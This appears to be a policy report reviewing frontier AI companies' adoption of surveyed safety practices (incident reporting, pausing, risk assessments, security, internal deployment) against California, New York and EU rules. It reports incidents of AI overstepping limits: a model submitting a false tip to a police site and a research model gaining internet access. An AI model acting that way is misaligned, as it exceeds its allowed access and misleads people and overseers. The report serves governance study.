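In the survey, 49 of 51 respondents agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other (mean agreement score 1.72). In 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reported finding no public information on how far companies did so.

Companies now publish some incidents, though not always promptly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and called the impact minimal. In one case that July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Publishing incidents depends on monitoring as much as on openness, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

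California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines are stricter than anything in the survey, but they apply to a narrower set of incidents, mainly those involving serious harm or serious loss of control. The false tip would probably not qualify. None of the three texts requires companies to tell competitors about near misses so that they can learn from them.

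### Pausing: promises and conditions

Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities had a mean rating of 1.61 among surveyed experts. Anthropic made the first formal commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, and four more joined later. By December 2025, most of the twelve policies that METR compared included conditions for halting development or deployment.

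Some companies made their safety commitments conditional on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind had already written that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its policy. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges, and its reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost".

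Karnofsky and Kaplan explained Anthropic's decision by pointing to less careful rivals and ambiguous evidence of danger. OpenAI's and DeepMind's conditions reflect the same worry about rivals. That worry is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, so a company that wanted to make its promise conditional on what competitors did could have done so then. Employees, customers and legislators would have known how much to rely on it.

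In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to pause, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company can meet or fail that condition alone, so the companies give up very little by making the offers. The offers are still useful to a government that wants to negotiate a treaty, because the companies would find it awkward to oppose terms they had proposed.

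In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order concerned access to a finished model, and nobody has yet ordered a company to stop training one.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had already paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

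On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

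Two competitors each stopped within three months, at a time of intense rivalry, without waiting for the other to agree. Their decisions disprove the strongest version of the claim that a company can't stop alone. They also gave the companies practice at stopping. A company that has never halted a large training run may not know who has the authority to do it or how long it takes.

They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would accept a long pause. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival carries on at the same pace. An 11-day pause would use up about a fifth of the company's lead. A two-year pause would use up the whole lead in the first two months, and for the other 22 the company would fall further behind while its revenue, staff and influence probably shrank.

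The effect on safety is also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is presumably partly because other companies keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. The delay could still be useful if the time goes into better security.

Neither company did quite what the survey's statement describes. OpenAI stopped to repair its containment and could restart once that was done. Anthropic stopped at a convenient point between training runs. The weakened commitments were meant for a harder case, in which a model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody knows how to fix, so the company can't name a date for resuming. No company has yet faced that case publicly.

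The law doesn't fill this gap. Signatories to the EU code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. California can enforce a company's promise to pause only while that promise stays in the company's framework. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments later removed it.

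### Publishing risk assessments

Thirty-two of the 37 people who rated this practice agreed with it, and the mean rating was 1.43. Under the practice, a company should provide test results and justify accepting the risks that remain.

Anthropic left five passages out of the public version of its February 2026 risk report but let METR read them. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. After reviewing the report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic still decides what to withhold, but an outside reviewer can tell readers whether the missing passages matter.

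OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and Transluce will see some of that documentation. Other companies publish less reliably. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and New York will require much the same. Under the EU code, developers send the full report to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

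### Security against states

Survey respondents gave a mean score of 1.40 to the statement that security should eventually match that of intelligence agencies. No leading company claims to have reached this standard, but the statement sets no deadline, so any of them can say it is still working towards that level.

In 2025 Anthropic was the only developer with a stated plan to protect its weights from state-level attackers, and it has since turned that goal into a recommendation for the whole industry. It claimed to be well protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its security standard left out insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. This is a large exception, because an outside attacker can often get in through an employee's account. DeepMind claimed only level 2 on RAND's security scale. xAI claimed, without giving evidence, that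 it could keep out motivated attackers who weren't backed by a state, and OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could resist.

No law requires AI developers to have security that can withstand state attackers. Signatories to the EU code must name the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, and California requires companies to describe how they protect their unreleased weights. A regulator could use these documents to show how far companies are from withstanding state attackers, but can't use them to make companies reach that level.

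### Treating internal use like a release

This was the least popular of the seven practices, with a mean of 0.97, and it changed the most in 2026. METR's pilot early in the year focused on models inside the companies. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

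Both companies now treat the first internal use of a model as a decision that needs its own safeguards, though neither measure is as demanding as the survey's statement, which would require the same kind of risk assessment for internal use as for a public launch.

California's law requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. The EU code also covers risks during development and use, but a company's main report is due when it puts a model on the European market, by which time its staff may have been using the model for months.

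### Did the lists cause any of this?

Adoption after publication doesn't show that a list had any effect, since companies already did some of these things in 2023.

The most direct claim that the Future of Life Institute's survey has influenced companies comes from the institute's own president, Max Tegmark. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, but gave no example of a decision that had changed. Participation has grown since the first edition, which shows that companies care how they look, but not that they would take a much harder step than answering a questionnaire, such as delaying a model.

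OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to tell why a company adopted a practice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and by November OpenAI had introduced a review at that stage. In between, however, OpenAI had dealt publicly with the Hugging Face attack and with a research model that got onto the internet, and either would have been reason enough for the review. Altman's pledge to embed assessors likewise followed both the attack and Anthropic's own pledge. Incidents and rivalry probably did more than any grade to prompt these changes, though the lists may have made it easier to decide what to do next.

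The evidence that recommendations work is better when the people making them are involved in the company's own process. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests for its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent, by METR's count. METR also proposed the idea of safety frameworks, which twelve companies had taken up by the end of 2025 without METR grading any of them. This is the clearest case of a written proposal from outsiders spreading through the industry.

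Expert support poorly predicts what companies adopt. Experts gave almost the same rating to publishing risk assessments (1.43) and to security that can withstand state attackers (1.40). Publishing risk assessments is now common and partly compulsory, but no company has achieved that level of security. Cost explains this difference much better than expert support does.

### The record in one table

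New York's requirements largely follow California's, so they share a column.

| Practice | Mean, 2023 | Leading companies by December 2026 | EU code, for signatories | California now, New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | Widely adopted, but the results often don't settle whether a model is safe | Required | Companies must publish their method and follow it |
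| Outside audits | 1.80 | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits on access or publication | Outside evaluation required, with exceptions | Disclosure only |
| Reporting incidents | 1.72 | Partly adopted, sometimes late | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Pausing if a model is too dangerous | 1.61 | Commitments weakened; short pauses for other reasons | No automatic pause; companies must judge the risk acceptable before proceeding | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
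| Publishing risk assessments | 1.43 | Common, with large differences in quality | Full report to regulators, sometimes a public summary | Public summary required |
| State-level security | 1.40 | Not achieved by any company | Not required | Not required |
| Treating internal use like a release | 0.97 | Partly adopted, mostly during 2026 | Partly covered | Assessment summaries go to the state, not the public |
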